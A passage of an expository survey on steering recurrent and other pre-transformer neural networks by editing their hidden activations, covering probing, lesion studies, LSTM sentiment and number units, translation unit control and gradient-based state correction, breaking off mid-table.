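# Steering neural networks through their hidden representations before and beyond transformers

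## What an intervention on a hidden representation is

Steering a neural network through its hidden representations means changing what it outputs by editing the numbers it computes between input and output, while leaving the input and the trained weights unchanged. A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below, applies a nonlinear function and outputs a single number, its activation. Training fixes the weights, but the activations depend on the input. The vector of activations at one layer is the network's hidden representation of that input.

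Most current work on steering concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, and usually adds a steering vector to their activations. Researchers edited the activations of other kinds of network before that, and some continued to do so afterwards. Inspecting activations without editing them is also an old practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, traces it to the 1980s and to a 1991 study by Jeffrey Elman. Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it read a sentence word by word.

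### Recurrent, convolutional and encoder–decoder networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state $h_t$, from each time step to the next. In the simplest version, $h_t$ is a nonlinear function of the current input $x_t$ and the previous state $h_{t-1}$, and an output layer turns $h_t$ into a prediction, such as a probability for every possible next word. Any information the network keeps about earlier words must pass through the hidden state.

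The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a memory cell $c_t$ beside the hidden state. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) gives the computation at each time step as follows (the review writes $s$ for the memory cell; $c$ is the more common letter):

$$g_t = \tanh(W_{gx}x_t + W_{gh}h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
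$$i_t = \sigma(W_{ix}x_t + W_{ih}h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_{fx}x_t + W_{fh}h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_{ox}x_t + W_{oh}h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$c_t = g_t \odot i_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$
$$h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $g_t$ is new content that can be added to the cell. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it is added, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell is kept, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell passes to the hidden state. A gate lets nothing through at 0 and everything through at 1.

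These equations determine how an edit affects later steps in the sequence. A change to $h_t$ alters the current prediction, but it reaches the next step only through the gates and the new content, which depend on the previous hidden state. A change to $c_t$ also stays in the cell, where the forget gate scales it down at every step. If a unit's forget gate stays at 0.9, about 35 per cent of the change remains after ten steps, while at 0.5 only about a thousandth remains. A lasting effect therefore requires editing the cell or repeating the edit at each step.

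A convolutional network, the standard design for images for most of the 2010s, slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a two-dimensional grid of activations, called a channel, with high values where the pattern it responds to appears. A layer with 512 channels of 14 by 14 positions holds 100,352 activations. An experimenter can switch off a whole channel or change only the part that corresponds to one region of the image.

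Other networks combine an encoder, which compresses an input into a latent code, with a decoder, which produces an output from that code. In the translator built in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the encoder's final hidden state initialises the decoder, and the top layer of that state is also part of the decoder's input at every time step. If an edit changes only the decoder's initial state, the decoder still receives the unedited top layer at every step. A generator is a decoder without an encoder that makes an image from a randomly drawn latent code.

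### Replacing h and letting the rest run

Cutting a network at some layer splits it into a lower part $F$ and an upper part $G$. For an input $x$, the network computes the hidden representation $h = F(x)$ and then the output $y = G(h)$. An intervention replaces $h$ with an edited vector $h'$ and computes $y' = G(h')$. In a recurrent network, $G$ includes all the later time steps.

Changing the input differs from intervening on the hidden vector, because a new input $x'$ can only lead to a hidden vector that $F$ can produce, and that vector usually differs from the old one in many respects at once. Replacing "dog" with "dogs" changes the noun's grammatical number, but also its spelling and its frequency in the training text. Retraining changes $F$ and $G$ themselves, for every input, and nobody chooses the individual changes. Some interventions do have the same effect as changing the weights.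 Setting a unit to zero on every input is equivalent to cutting all its outgoing connections, and adding one fixed vector on every input is equivalent to changing the constant terms of the next layer. Unlike a change to the weights, however, an intervention can be removed at any moment and can be made to depend on the input.

A representation with two units is enough to show the basic operations. Let $h = (3, 1)$, and let $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ be a direction of length 1 along which some property varies. The amount of $v$ in $h$ is the dot product $v \cdot h = 0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$. Suppose the upper part of the network also uses a second, unrelated property along $w = (0.8, -0.6)$, at right angles to $v$. Its value is $w \cdot h = 0.8 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 1 = 1.8$.

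| Operation | $h'$ | Length of the change | $v \cdot h'$ | $w \cdot h'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (3, 1) | 0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Clamp the second unit to −1 | (3, −1) | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Set the first unit to zero | (0, 1) | 3 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Add $2v$ | (4.2, 2.6) | 2 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Remove the part along $v$ | (1.44, −1.08) | 2.6 | 0 | 1.8 |

Removing the part along $v$ means subtracting $2.6v = (1.56, 2.08)$ from $h$. Both edits along $v$ leave the unrelated property unchanged, but both edits to single units disturb it, because each unit contributes to both properties. Editing single units works cleanly when a unit is dedicated to the property, as with the sentiment unit that researchers at OpenAI found in a recurrent network in 2017. In real networks, unlike in this example, the directions for two properties are seldom at right angles, and the upper layers are not linear.

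Zero is also not a neutral value for every unit. If the first unit averages 2.8 over many inputs, setting it to zero moves the state far from its usual values, whereas setting it to 2.8 removes little besides the information specific to this input. Many experimenters therefore ablate a unit by setting it to its mean.

Another operation copies values from a different run of the same network. Suppose a second input produces the hidden vector $(-1, 2)$. Copying its second unit into the first run gives $(3, 2)$, and copying the whole vector gives $(-1, 2)$. One can also replace only the amount of $v$, which is 1.0 in the second run, by subtracting $1.6v$ from $h$. This gives $(2.04, -0.28)$ and leaves the value along $w$ at 1.8. The network produces each copied value for some input, but it may never produce the resulting combination.

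### Why reading a property out is not enough

Probing uses the same vectors as intervention and is easy to confuse with it. A researcher runs the network over many inputs, stores the activations at some layer, labels them with a property and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) did this with an LSTM language model and the grammatical number of the verb. Their probes recovered singular or plural from the upper layer's memory cell with a mean accuracy of 0.91 on sentences where the model gave the correct verb form the higher probability and 0.65 where it gave the wrong form the higher probability, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

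The gap suggests that the model relies on the information, but a probe cannot establish that. Researchers train the probe separately from the network, and it plays no part in the network's computation (*Probing Classifiers*, 2021), so its success shows only that activations correlate with labels.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that takes three whole numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and has three hidden units, which hold $i + j$, $i + j + k$ and $k$. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals the middle unit. For the input (2, 5, 1), the hidden vector is (7, 8, 1) and the output is 8. A probe on the first unit recovers $i + j$ perfectly, but changing that unit from 7 to 100 leaves the output at 8. Changing the middle unit from 8 to 20 changes the output to 20.

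The same thing happens in trained networks. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) took models that judge whether one sentence follows from another and probed them for properties such as the tense of the main verb. Some of the models had been trained on control data in which the property was of no use for the task, and the probes still recovered it reliably. Probe accuracy can even be a poor measure of how easily a property can be extracted. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a 2020 comparison by Voita and Titov, in which probes at one layer reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on a real task and 91.9 per cent on a control task. The number of bits needed to encode the labels given the activations separated the tasks far better, at 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control. But this also measures only extraction, not whether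 the network uses the property.

An intervention directly tests whether a model uses the information in its representations, and a probe can help to design it. Giulianelli and colleagues used their classifiers to alter the LSTM's state in mid-sentence, and the model's accuracy on verbs rose considerably. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) removes the information instead. It trains a linear probe, projects its direction out of the activations, and repeats this with new probes until a linear probe can find no more number information. Then it checks whether the model's behaviour has changed. According to *Probing Classifiers*, Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can find features the model uses, while a 2021 removal study concluded that they do not always do so.

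### What an experiment has to measure

A changed output is weak evidence by itself, since almost any large enough disturbance will change it. The experimenter should predict the direction of the change beforehand. If $v$ stands for plural, adding it should raise the probability of plural verbs and subtracting it should lower it. The experimenter should also measure the rest of the behaviour, such as whether the text is still fluent, whether a classifier still recognises its other classes, or whether the image still shows the same face. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* combines both requirements by defining a good intervention as one that changes one intended factor, leaves the others as intact as it can, and has an effect in the predicted direction.

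The experiment also needs a control edit that changes as many units as the real edit, or moves the state as far, but in units or directions chosen at random. In their 2021 removal study, Elazar and colleagues deleted as many random directions as directions that encoded the property. If the random edit does as much harm as the real one, the harm is not evidence about the property. Random edits of the same size can have quite different effects, so the experimenter must repeat them and report the average.

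Random directions are a rather easy control to beat. In a layer of 650 units, as in the LSTM of Giulianelli and colleagues, a random direction of length 1 typically has a dot product of only about 0.04 with any given $v$, so it will barely change the property. Beating random directions shows that the direction matters, but not that $v$ is the only direction that would work, or the best one.

### Simulated lesions and word arithmetic

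In the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists deliberately damaged networks to see whether their errors would resemble those of patients with brain injuries. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes an early case in which Hinton and Sejnowski (1986) trained a network to map 20 three-letter words to semantic features through 20 intermediate units. Removing a single intermediate unit made 1.4 per cent of the responses wrong, and 59 per cent of these errors were the exact meaning of another word.

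Hinton and Shallice (1991) built a larger model of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may read "river" aloud as "ocean". The network had 28 input units for letters in particular positions, 40 intermediate units and 68 "sememe" units for features of meaning, such as having legs. Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged activation with the sememe units and pulled an imperfect pattern towards the meaning of a known word. The network learned 40 words in five categories. Hinton and Shallice then removed random units, cut random connections or added noise, ten times for each type of lesion, and presented all the words again. They counted a response only if the damaged network's output was close to the meaning of one word (a cosine above 0.8) and clearly closer to it than to any other. They counted all other outputs as omissions.

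Every type of lesion except one produced semantic errors ("cat" read as "dog"), visual errors ("cat" as "cot") and errors of both kinds at once ("cat" as "rat") more often than random responses would have. The exception was cutting the connections from the sememe units to the clean-up units, which the network withstood best. The lesion's location mattered somewhat, since damage near the input produced more visual errors and damage near the output more semantic ones. After a lesion to the connections from the clean-up units back to the sememe units, the network still read 75 per cent of the food words correctly, but at most 34 per cent of the words in any other category. This turned out to be an accident of training, since a second network trained from different random starting weights showed no such effect.

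Only some of these lesions are interventions in the strict sense. Removing a unit is the same as holding it at zero, but cutting a connection changes a weight. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, write that Hinton and Shallice added the noise to activations, but Plaut and Shallice write that Hinton and Shallice added it to weights. Plaut and Shallice are probably right, since Shallice worked on both of the earlier papers. The distinction can affect results. Guest and colleagues found that several forms of damage had equivalent effects in a model of routine action, but not in a model of word meaning, where the outcome depended on statistical regularities in the training patterns.

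The lesion studies damaged networks to study the resulting errors, and did not try to steer the output towards a chosen result. Vector arithmetic came closer to steering. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained a recurrent language model and took one vector for each word from its input weights. They found that the difference between two words' vectors often represented a relation between the words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a point close to "queen". The method correctly answered almost 40 per cent of 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as which word is to "law" as "years" is to "year".

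This is the same arithmetic as adding $2v$ to $h$, but it took place outside the network. The word vectors are weights, identical in every sentence, and Mikolov, Yih and Zweig compared the resulting point with other word vectors. They did not put it back into the language model, so it affected no hidden states or predictions. Their finding is therefore about the geometry of the input weights. To intervene, they would have had to add the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" to an activation while the model was reading a sentence, and then record which words it predicted next.

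## Fixing and silencing single units in recurrent networks

Editing a single unit can change one property without affecting others only if the unit is dedicated to that property. Several research groups found LSTM units that seemed to meet this condition, but they disagreed about how much of a property one unit represents.

### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a multiplicative LSTM on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. This LSTM variant multiplies a transformed copy of the previous hidden state, entry by entry, by a vector computed from the current input, then passes the product to the gates. The network had one layer of 4,096 units and read text one byte (in ordinary English, one character) at a time. Its only task was to predict the next byte, and training took about a month.

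To find out what the network had learned, Radford and colleagues ran it over labelled texts, took the final values of the memory cell and squashed them to the range from −1 to 1. They then trained a linear classifier on these 4,096 numbers, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. On one set of film-review sentences, the classifier needed only a dozen labelled examples to match some earlier systems trained on the full data, which suggested that few of the units mattered. Inspecting the weights, they found one unit that corresponded directly to sentiment.

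On film reviews from the IMDB website, this unit's final values formed two well-separated clusters for positive and negative reviews. A single threshold on the unit classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, while a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88 per cent. Radford and colleagues inferred that this unit holds almost all the sentiment information the model retains, but the comparison supports only the weaker claim that the other units add little to this one. The other units could still hold copies of the same information. Radford and colleagues did not report a classifier trained on the other 4,095 units, which would test this.

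Radford and colleagues tested whether the unit affects what the model writes by clamping it at −1 or 1 at every step while the model generated reviews. They published five random samples for each setting. All five samples at 1 are favourable. The samples at −1 contain complaints, but three begin with praise, such as "Great little item" or "great product but no seller". The training data held over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews, and they suggest that this imbalance may explain the praise in the negative samples.

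The paper reports no success rate, no samples from the unclamped model and no comparison with clamping other units. Since most training reviews were favourable, the model would probably write mainly favourable ones without any edit. The negative samples are therefore better evidence of the edit's effect, but the edit worked less well in them.

Radford and colleagues could not explain why sentiment was concentrated in a single unit. They suggested that the LSTM's gates might make this more likely, because each gate value multiplies only one unit's cell.

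### Setting units in a translator

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues measured how often such an edit succeeds. They trained two-layer LSTM encoder–decoders with 500 units per layer on United Nations documents. Each model either translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, or copied the English input. For each of these six tasks, they trained three models on separate sets of 500,000 sentences, for 18 models in all.

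They began by ranking the units in the encoder's top layer without using any linguistic labels. If separately trained models learn similar things, they reasoned, a unit with a close counterpart in another model is probably important. One of their four rankings scores unit $i$ of model $m$ by its highest correlation $\rho$, positive or negative, with any unit $j$ of any other model $m'$:

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|$$

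A second ranking favours units with good counterparts in all the other models, and a third favours units that a linear combination of another model's units can predict. The fourth ranks directions instead of single units.

To check the rankings, Bau and colleagues ran the encoder, set some units to zero at every word and let the decoder translate from the result. They measured the damage in BLEU, the usual automatic score for translation, which runs from 0 to 100. BLEU averages the shares of a translation's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a human translation, and lowers the score if the output is too short. With any of the three unit rankings, erasing the top 10 per cent of units (50 of them) lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 10 per cent lowered it by 2 to 3. In the ranking of directions, removing only the top five lowered it by 15 points.

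Many of the top units turned out to track things that nobody would want to steer. In one English–Spanish model, a word's position in the sentence accounted for 92 per cent of the variance of the unit that MaxCorr ranked first. For controlling translations, Bau and colleagues therefore selected units with labels, in five steps:

1. Tag the words of the source and target sentences with a property, such as past or present tense.
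2. Align each source word with its translation.
3. For each encoder unit, fit a simple statistical model that predicts the property of the translated word from the unit's activation at the source word, and rank the units by how well this works.
4. At each source word with the property, set the best unit or units to a chosen value $\alpha$ and translate again.
5. Tag and align the new translation, and count a success if the source word now corresponds to a word with the desired property.

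The paper defines the value as $\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$, where $\mu_1$ is the unit's mean activation for the property to change from, $\mu_2$ is its mean for the property to change to, and $\beta$ sets the strength. As written, a positive $\beta$ moves the activation away from the target mean. Suppose a unit averages −0.4 on past-tense verbs and 0.4 on present-tense verbs, and we want to change past to present. Then $\beta = 1$ gives −1.2, which is further from the present-tense mean, while $\beta = -1$ gives exactly that mean and $\beta = -2$ gives 1.2. Either $\beta$ must be negative or the paper has swapped the descriptions of the two means. The slip does not affect the success rates, because Bau and colleagues tried a range of values of $\alpha$ and reported the best.

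In an English–Spanish translation model, setting one unit changed past to present in 67 per cent of cases and present to past in 49 per cent. At the best success rate, the translations lost 2 BLEU points. Of 3,235 present-tense verbs, only 256 stayed in the present, while 1,363 no longer corresponded to any word with a tense. Bau and colleagues call this second outcome a partial success, although a garbled translation would be counted the same way. Success was much lower for grammatical number (37 per cent) and gender (21 per cent), even with five units set at once, and setting more did not help.

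Editing a single unit can change several words of a translation, but it can also make the translation meaningless. "The interested parties" normally became *Las partes interesadas*. Setting a number unit to 0.125 at the word "parties" changed the translation to *La parte interesada*, where the decoder also made the article and adjective singular to agree with the noun. Setting the unit to 0.5 produced *Gran útil* ("great useful"), which is still singular but meaningless.

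Bau and colleagues needed extreme values for some of the tense examples, setting the units to 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. An LSTM's hidden state always lies between −1 and 1, so the decoder never receives such values in normal use. These examples show that the decoder's output is sensitive to the unit, but they are weak evidence about how it uses the unit in an ordinary translation. The Spanish example is stronger evidence because the present tense appeared with the unit at 0, which is within this range.

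Tense units recur across models. In the published version of their paper, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2019) started from the best tense unit in an English–Arabic model and found its closest counterpart in each of the other models. In 7 of the other 14 translation models, that counterpart was also the model's best predictor of tense. In two of the three models that only copied English, the counterpart did not predict tense at all.

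### Two units that carry grammatical number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, tested every unit of an LSTM language model in turn. The model has two layers of 650 units, and Giulianelli and colleagues had edited its state with classifiers a year earlier. They built sentences from templates such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy", with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The model counted as correct on a sentence if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

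They then fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, and repeated the tests. Only zeroing unit 776 or unit 988 consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the difficult sentences, in which another noun of the opposite grammatical number stands between subject and verb. The table gives selected results in per cent. A dash marks a drop of less than 10 per cent.

| Sentence | Intact model | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
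|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |

Silencing unit 776 reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and silencing unit 988 only when it was singular, so Lakretz and colleagues called them the plural and the singular unit. In both units, the input gate opens when a subject of the matching number appears and largely closes afterwards, while the forget gate stays near 1 until the verb. This lets the cell remember the subject's number as other nouns go by.

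Another unit, number 1150, seems to control these gates. Lakretz and colleagues found it by training a regression to predict how many phrases are still open at each word. Its activation is high from the subject to the verb and then drops abruptly. It has exceptionally strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and strong negative ones to their input gates, so while it is active the number units keep their contents and store nothing new. The evidence for this role comes from weights and activations. Silencing unit 1150 alone, one of the 1,300 tests, did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance. On most of the sentences with an intervening noun, silencing a group of syntax-related units reduced accuracy more than silencing random groups of the same size did.

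The network could still handle the short sentences in the table after losing either number unit because it also stores number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten more units that encode the number of the most recent noun, whether or not it is the subject. Silencing all ten together lowered accuracy on short sentences significantly more than silencing random sets of ten units, of which they tested 1,000. Tests of one unit at a time had missed these units, presumably because the other nine still worked when one was silenced.

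This division of labour leaves the network unable to handle one long-distance agreement inside another, as *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) points out. In "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", the number units are already storing the number of "keys". The inner verb "holds" therefore depends on the short-range units, which respond to "cabinets" instead of "man". The network handles the outer verb "are" more easily, although it is further from its subject.

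### Learning which units to set

Testing units one at a time misses effects that need several units, and testing all combinations is not feasible, since 1,300 units form about 118 billion sets of four. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, instead learned by gradient descent which units to change and what values to give them. They replaced the hidden state $h$ with

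$$\hat{h} = (1 - m) \odot h + m \odot b$$

Each entry of the mask $m$ is 0 or 1. A unit keeps its activation if its entry is 0 and takes the corresponding value from the learned vector $b$ if its entry is 1. The ablations of Lakretz and colleagues are the special case where the mask has a single 1 and the corresponding value in $b$ is zero.

Training minimises the probability of the verb form that the model originally ranks higher, divided by the probability of the other form. An intervention succeeds when this ratio falls below 1. A limit on the number of ones in the mask keeps it small. Gradient descent cannot make an entry jump from 0 to 1, so De Cao and colleagues let the entries take random intermediate values during training and rounded them at the end. They also penalised changes to the model's predictions at other words.

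In the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues had studied, a mask applied at every word flipped the verb's number in 99.3 per cent of cases and changed 3.3 units on average. A mask applied only at the subject flipped it in 88.8 per cent of cases with five units. De Cao and colleagues also used masks to flip the model's preferred pronoun in sentences of the form "The [occupation] [verb] because he/she". Masks at every word succeeded in all cases with an average of 3.3 units, while masks at the subject alone succeeded in 95.8 per cent with 5.7.

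The method does not guarantee the smallest possible set, and different runs found different sets. Over 25 runs with the mask applied at every word, unit 776 appeared every time and unit 988 in 44 per cent of the runs. This partly agrees with the ablation results, but units 79 and 498 also appeared in every run, and neither had stood out when silenced alone. The learned values for unit 776 were −1 for one verb form and about 0.5 for the other, neither close to the zero used in the ablations.

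The units that the method selected for editing at the subject alone, for both verbs and pronouns, are all in the first layer. Units 776 and 988 are in the second, so neither is among them. The LSTM equations suggest why the method selected only first-layer units. Editing a second-layer unit's hidden state at the subject doesn't change its memory cell, which still holds the original grammatical number. A first-layer edit enters the second layer as input at the same word, and the second layer can store it in its cells. This fits the hypothesis of De Cao and colleagues that the units they found start a memory that other units then hold.

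De Cao and colleagues conclude that these small sets of units play no other discernible role. Their penalty for side effects hardly changed the number of units or the success rate for verbs, which supports this conclusion. But they drew the training and test sentences from the same templates and short word lists, so they would have missed a second function that appears only in other kinds of text.

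### Whether one concept occupies one unit

To explain the gap between tense and gender, Bau and colleagues conjectured that the encoder spreads number and gender over more units than tense. Their other results fit this poorly for number, which was harder to control than tense even though a single unit detected plural nouns more accurately. That unit, in an English–Spanish model, had an F1 score of 0.87, while the tense unit they examined in an English–Arabic model scored 0.56. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and its maximum is 1.)

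Spanish makes gender harder to change than tense. A verb can appear in either tense, but most nouns have a fixed gender, so the translator can change the gender only by choosing a different noun. In one example, the translation of "questions" changed from the feminine *cuestiones* to the masculine *temas*, but often no suitable synonym exists. The edit also left the encoder's states at neighbouring words unchanged, and the decoder may have taken number or gender from those. The pronoun results of De Cao and colleagues show that a handful of units can control a gender distinction. But their test was easier because it only compared the probabilities of two words, while Bau and colleagues required a complete translation with the right form.

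Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, approached the question without ablating units. They measured how much the score of the right verb form, minus that of the wrong one, changes as the subject's word vector moves from a neutral point, midway between singular and plural, to its actual value. The chain rule of calculus divides this influence among all the routes from the subject to the verb through the network's gates and cells. Each route $p$ contributes the product of the derivatives along its steps, averaged over the points on the way:

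$$\chi = \sum_p \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{(n_1 \to n_2) \in p} \frac{\partial n_2}{\partial n_1}\right]$$

One route always carried the largest positive share. It enters the first layer's cell at the subject, passes immediately to the second layer's cell and stays there until the verb. When Lu and colleagues divided this route among the 650 second-layer units, the two units with the largest shares were the same two that Lakretz and colleagues had found by ablation.

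The two studies differ on what these units do. According to Lu and colleagues, both units matter for singular and plural subjects alike, in short sentences as well as long ones. They suspect that zero is not a neutral value in this network. The gate readings of Lakretz and colleagues support this. Unit 988 takes in a strong value for singular subjects and very little for plural ones, so its cell should already be near zero when the subject is plural. Setting the cell to zero would then change little, even if the network uses that near-zero value to represent a plural.

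Lu and colleagues overstate their result, though, when they call these the only important units in short sentences. They compared units along a single route. That route carried 33 to 47 per cent of the positive influence in the shortest sentences and 3 to 7 per cent in the longest, which had more than 41,000 routes. Silencing the ten short-range units had already shown that other units contribute.

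Derivatives only describe small changes, so Lu and colleagues also fixed parts of the network at their average values. They tested sentences like "the boy near the cars greets", where the intact model was right 87 per cent of the time. With the subject's main route fixed, accuracy fell to 51 per cent. With only that route left to vary, it was 70 per cent, so the route is necessary but not sufficient for the intact model's accuracy. These edits fixed or released all the units of a layer together, so they do not show that two units would suffice. Researchers studying image classifiers were also disputing how much single units matter.

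When Lu and colleagues fixed only the corresponding route from the intervening noun, accuracy rose to 93 per cent. The gain came from sentences in which that noun differed in number from the subject. Blocking misleading information improved the model's grammar without retraining and did not require a unit dedicated to number.

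## Correcting and filtering the whole state of a recurrent network

Lu and colleagues improved an LSTM's grammar by fixing one route through the network. Two years earlier, Giulianelli and colleagues had improved the same LSTM's grammar by using classifiers to determine how to change its whole state at one point in the sentence, without locating a route or a unit. Jaeger (2014), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, had already put a filter inside the loop of a much simpler recurrent network, where it acted on the whole state at every time step.

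### When the network loses the subject's number

Giulianelli and colleagues first looked for the point at which the LSTM's record of the subject's number fails, so that they could choose when to make their edit. Counting from the subject at position 0, their sentences had an attractor, a noun of the opposite number, at position 3 and the verb at position 6. They trained a separate classifier on the memory cell at each position and tested every classifier at every position. If the network coded number the same way throughout, a classifier trained at the subject would also work three words later.

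On sentences where the model chose the right verb form, the classifiers trained at positions 1 to 5 also worked at one another's positions, though slightly less well at the attractor. Those trained at the subject and the verb transferred poorly. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the LSTM represents number in at least two ways, with a short-lived "surface" code around the subject and a more stable "deep" code for the words in between. The later discovery of short-range units alongside the two long-range number units is consistent with this conclusion.

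On sentences where the model chose the wrong form, the classifiers were already less accurate at the subject and the next word, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor, at positions 4 and 5, their accuracy fell below chance. Below-chance accuracy on a two-way choice suggests that the state still contained information about number, most likely the attractor's number. Giulianelli and colleagues instead conclude that it no longer contained any.

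### Moving the state down a classifier's gradient

Because the problem began at the subject, Giulianelli and colleagues intervened there. They trained four classifiers to predict the verb's number, one for the hidden state and one for the memory cell of each layer. After the model had read the sentence up to the subject, they computed each classifier's error against the correct number and changed the activations slightly to reduce it. The model then read the rest of the sentence without further edits.

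Ulmer (2019), in *Recoding latent sentence representations*, writes this step out for logistic regression. Let $h$ be one of the four edited vectors and let $y$ be 1 for a plural verb and 0 for a singular one. The classifier's probability of a plural is $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, and its error is the cross-entropy

$$L = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

The update moves $h$ a short way in the direction that lowers $L$ fastest:

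$$h' = h - \eta \nabla_h L, \quad \eta = 0.5$$

To find the gradient, write $z = w \cdot h + b$. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $p$ is $(p-y)/(p(1-p))$, and that of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. Their product is $p - y$. Since the gradient of $z$ with respect to $h$ is $w$, the update becomes

$$h' = h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

For example, suppose the verb should be plural, with $h = (0.1, 0.6)$, $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$. Then $z = -0.4$ and $p = 0.40$, so the classifier gives singular a slightly higher probability. The update adds $0.5 \times 0.60 \times (2, -1)$, or about $(0.60, -0.30)$, which moves the state to $(0.70, 0.30)$ and raises the probability of a plural to 0.75. If $p$ had initially been 0.98, the update would have added only $(0.02, -0.01)$. The update is always parallel to $w$, and its length grows with the classifier's error.

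Giulianelli and colleagues tested the edit on a set of sentences that Gulordava and colleagues had published earlier in 2018, each with at least three words between subject and verb. The set contains 41 ordinary sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, in which random words of the same grammatical type replace the originals. The model's accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on the ordinary sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on the nonsense ones. The first gain amounts to only three sentences. The second amounts to 18 out of 369, which is firmer evidence, although the nonsense sentences reuse the structures of the 41 originals.

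In one example from Giulianelli and colleagues, the gain came almost entirely from making the wrong verb form less likely. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the unedited model slightly preferred "suggest", with a score of −5.70 against −5.75 for "suggests". (The paper calls these scores perplexities, but they are negative, so they must be log-probabilities.) After the edit, "suggests" scored −5.69 and "suggest" −6.44. The scores of the words between subject and verb changed by at most 0.025. On a small corpus, they also found no strong change in how well the model predicted words in general.

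The edit also made classifiers more accurate at recovering the number at positions after the edited word, and for some parts of the network the improvement grew as the sentence went on. Accuracy improved even for the gates, which the experimenters had not edited. A change to the memory cell can persist just because the forget gate keeps it, but for the improvement to grow or to reach the gates, the network's later computation must have used the change.

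The experimenters supplied the correct label $y$, which the model then had to predict. The method is therefore not a practical repair, because anyone who already knows the verb's number does not need the model to predict it. Using the classifier's own best guess as the label would not help either, since the update would push the state further towards the number the classifier already favoured. The experiment is still valid as a causal test. The label entered the network only as a small step along a direction that a classifier had found, and the model's choice of verb shifted towards the label, so the model uses information along that direction. A stricter test would also have supplied wrong labels, to see whether accuracy fell, and moved the state equally far in random directions. Giulianelli and colleagues report neither control.

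### Recoding during training

Ulmer, whose master's thesis one of Giulianelli's co-authors supervised, tried to do without the extra label and to apply the correction at every word, in training as well as in testing. The thesis calls this recoding and replaces the classifier's error with any error signal $\delta_t$ that depends on the state:

$$h_t' = h_t - \alpha_t \nabla_{h_t} \delta_t$$

The step size $\alpha_t$ can be a constant, a learned number or the output of a small additional network.

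Ulmer tried two kinds of signal. One, called surprisal, depends on the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. It still needs a correct answer, which the text itself provides. To keep the test fair, the model predicts each word before the correction and does not predict it again afterwards, so the corrected state can only help with later words.

The other signal is the model's uncertainty, which can be computed without the correct answer. Ulmer estimated it by computing the next-word probabilities several times, either with different random units switched off or with several separately initialised output layers, and averaging them. If $\hat{o}_c$ is the average probability of word $c$, the signal is the entropy $-\sum_c \hat{o}_c \log \hat{o}_c$. The entropy is high when the probability is spread over many words, so reducing it makes the model more confident.

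The thesis tested these signals on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, with four training runs per setting. It measured performance by perplexity, the geometric mean of the inverse probability that the model gives to each correct word, so lower is better.

| Model | Best test perplexity with a fixed step size |
|---|---|
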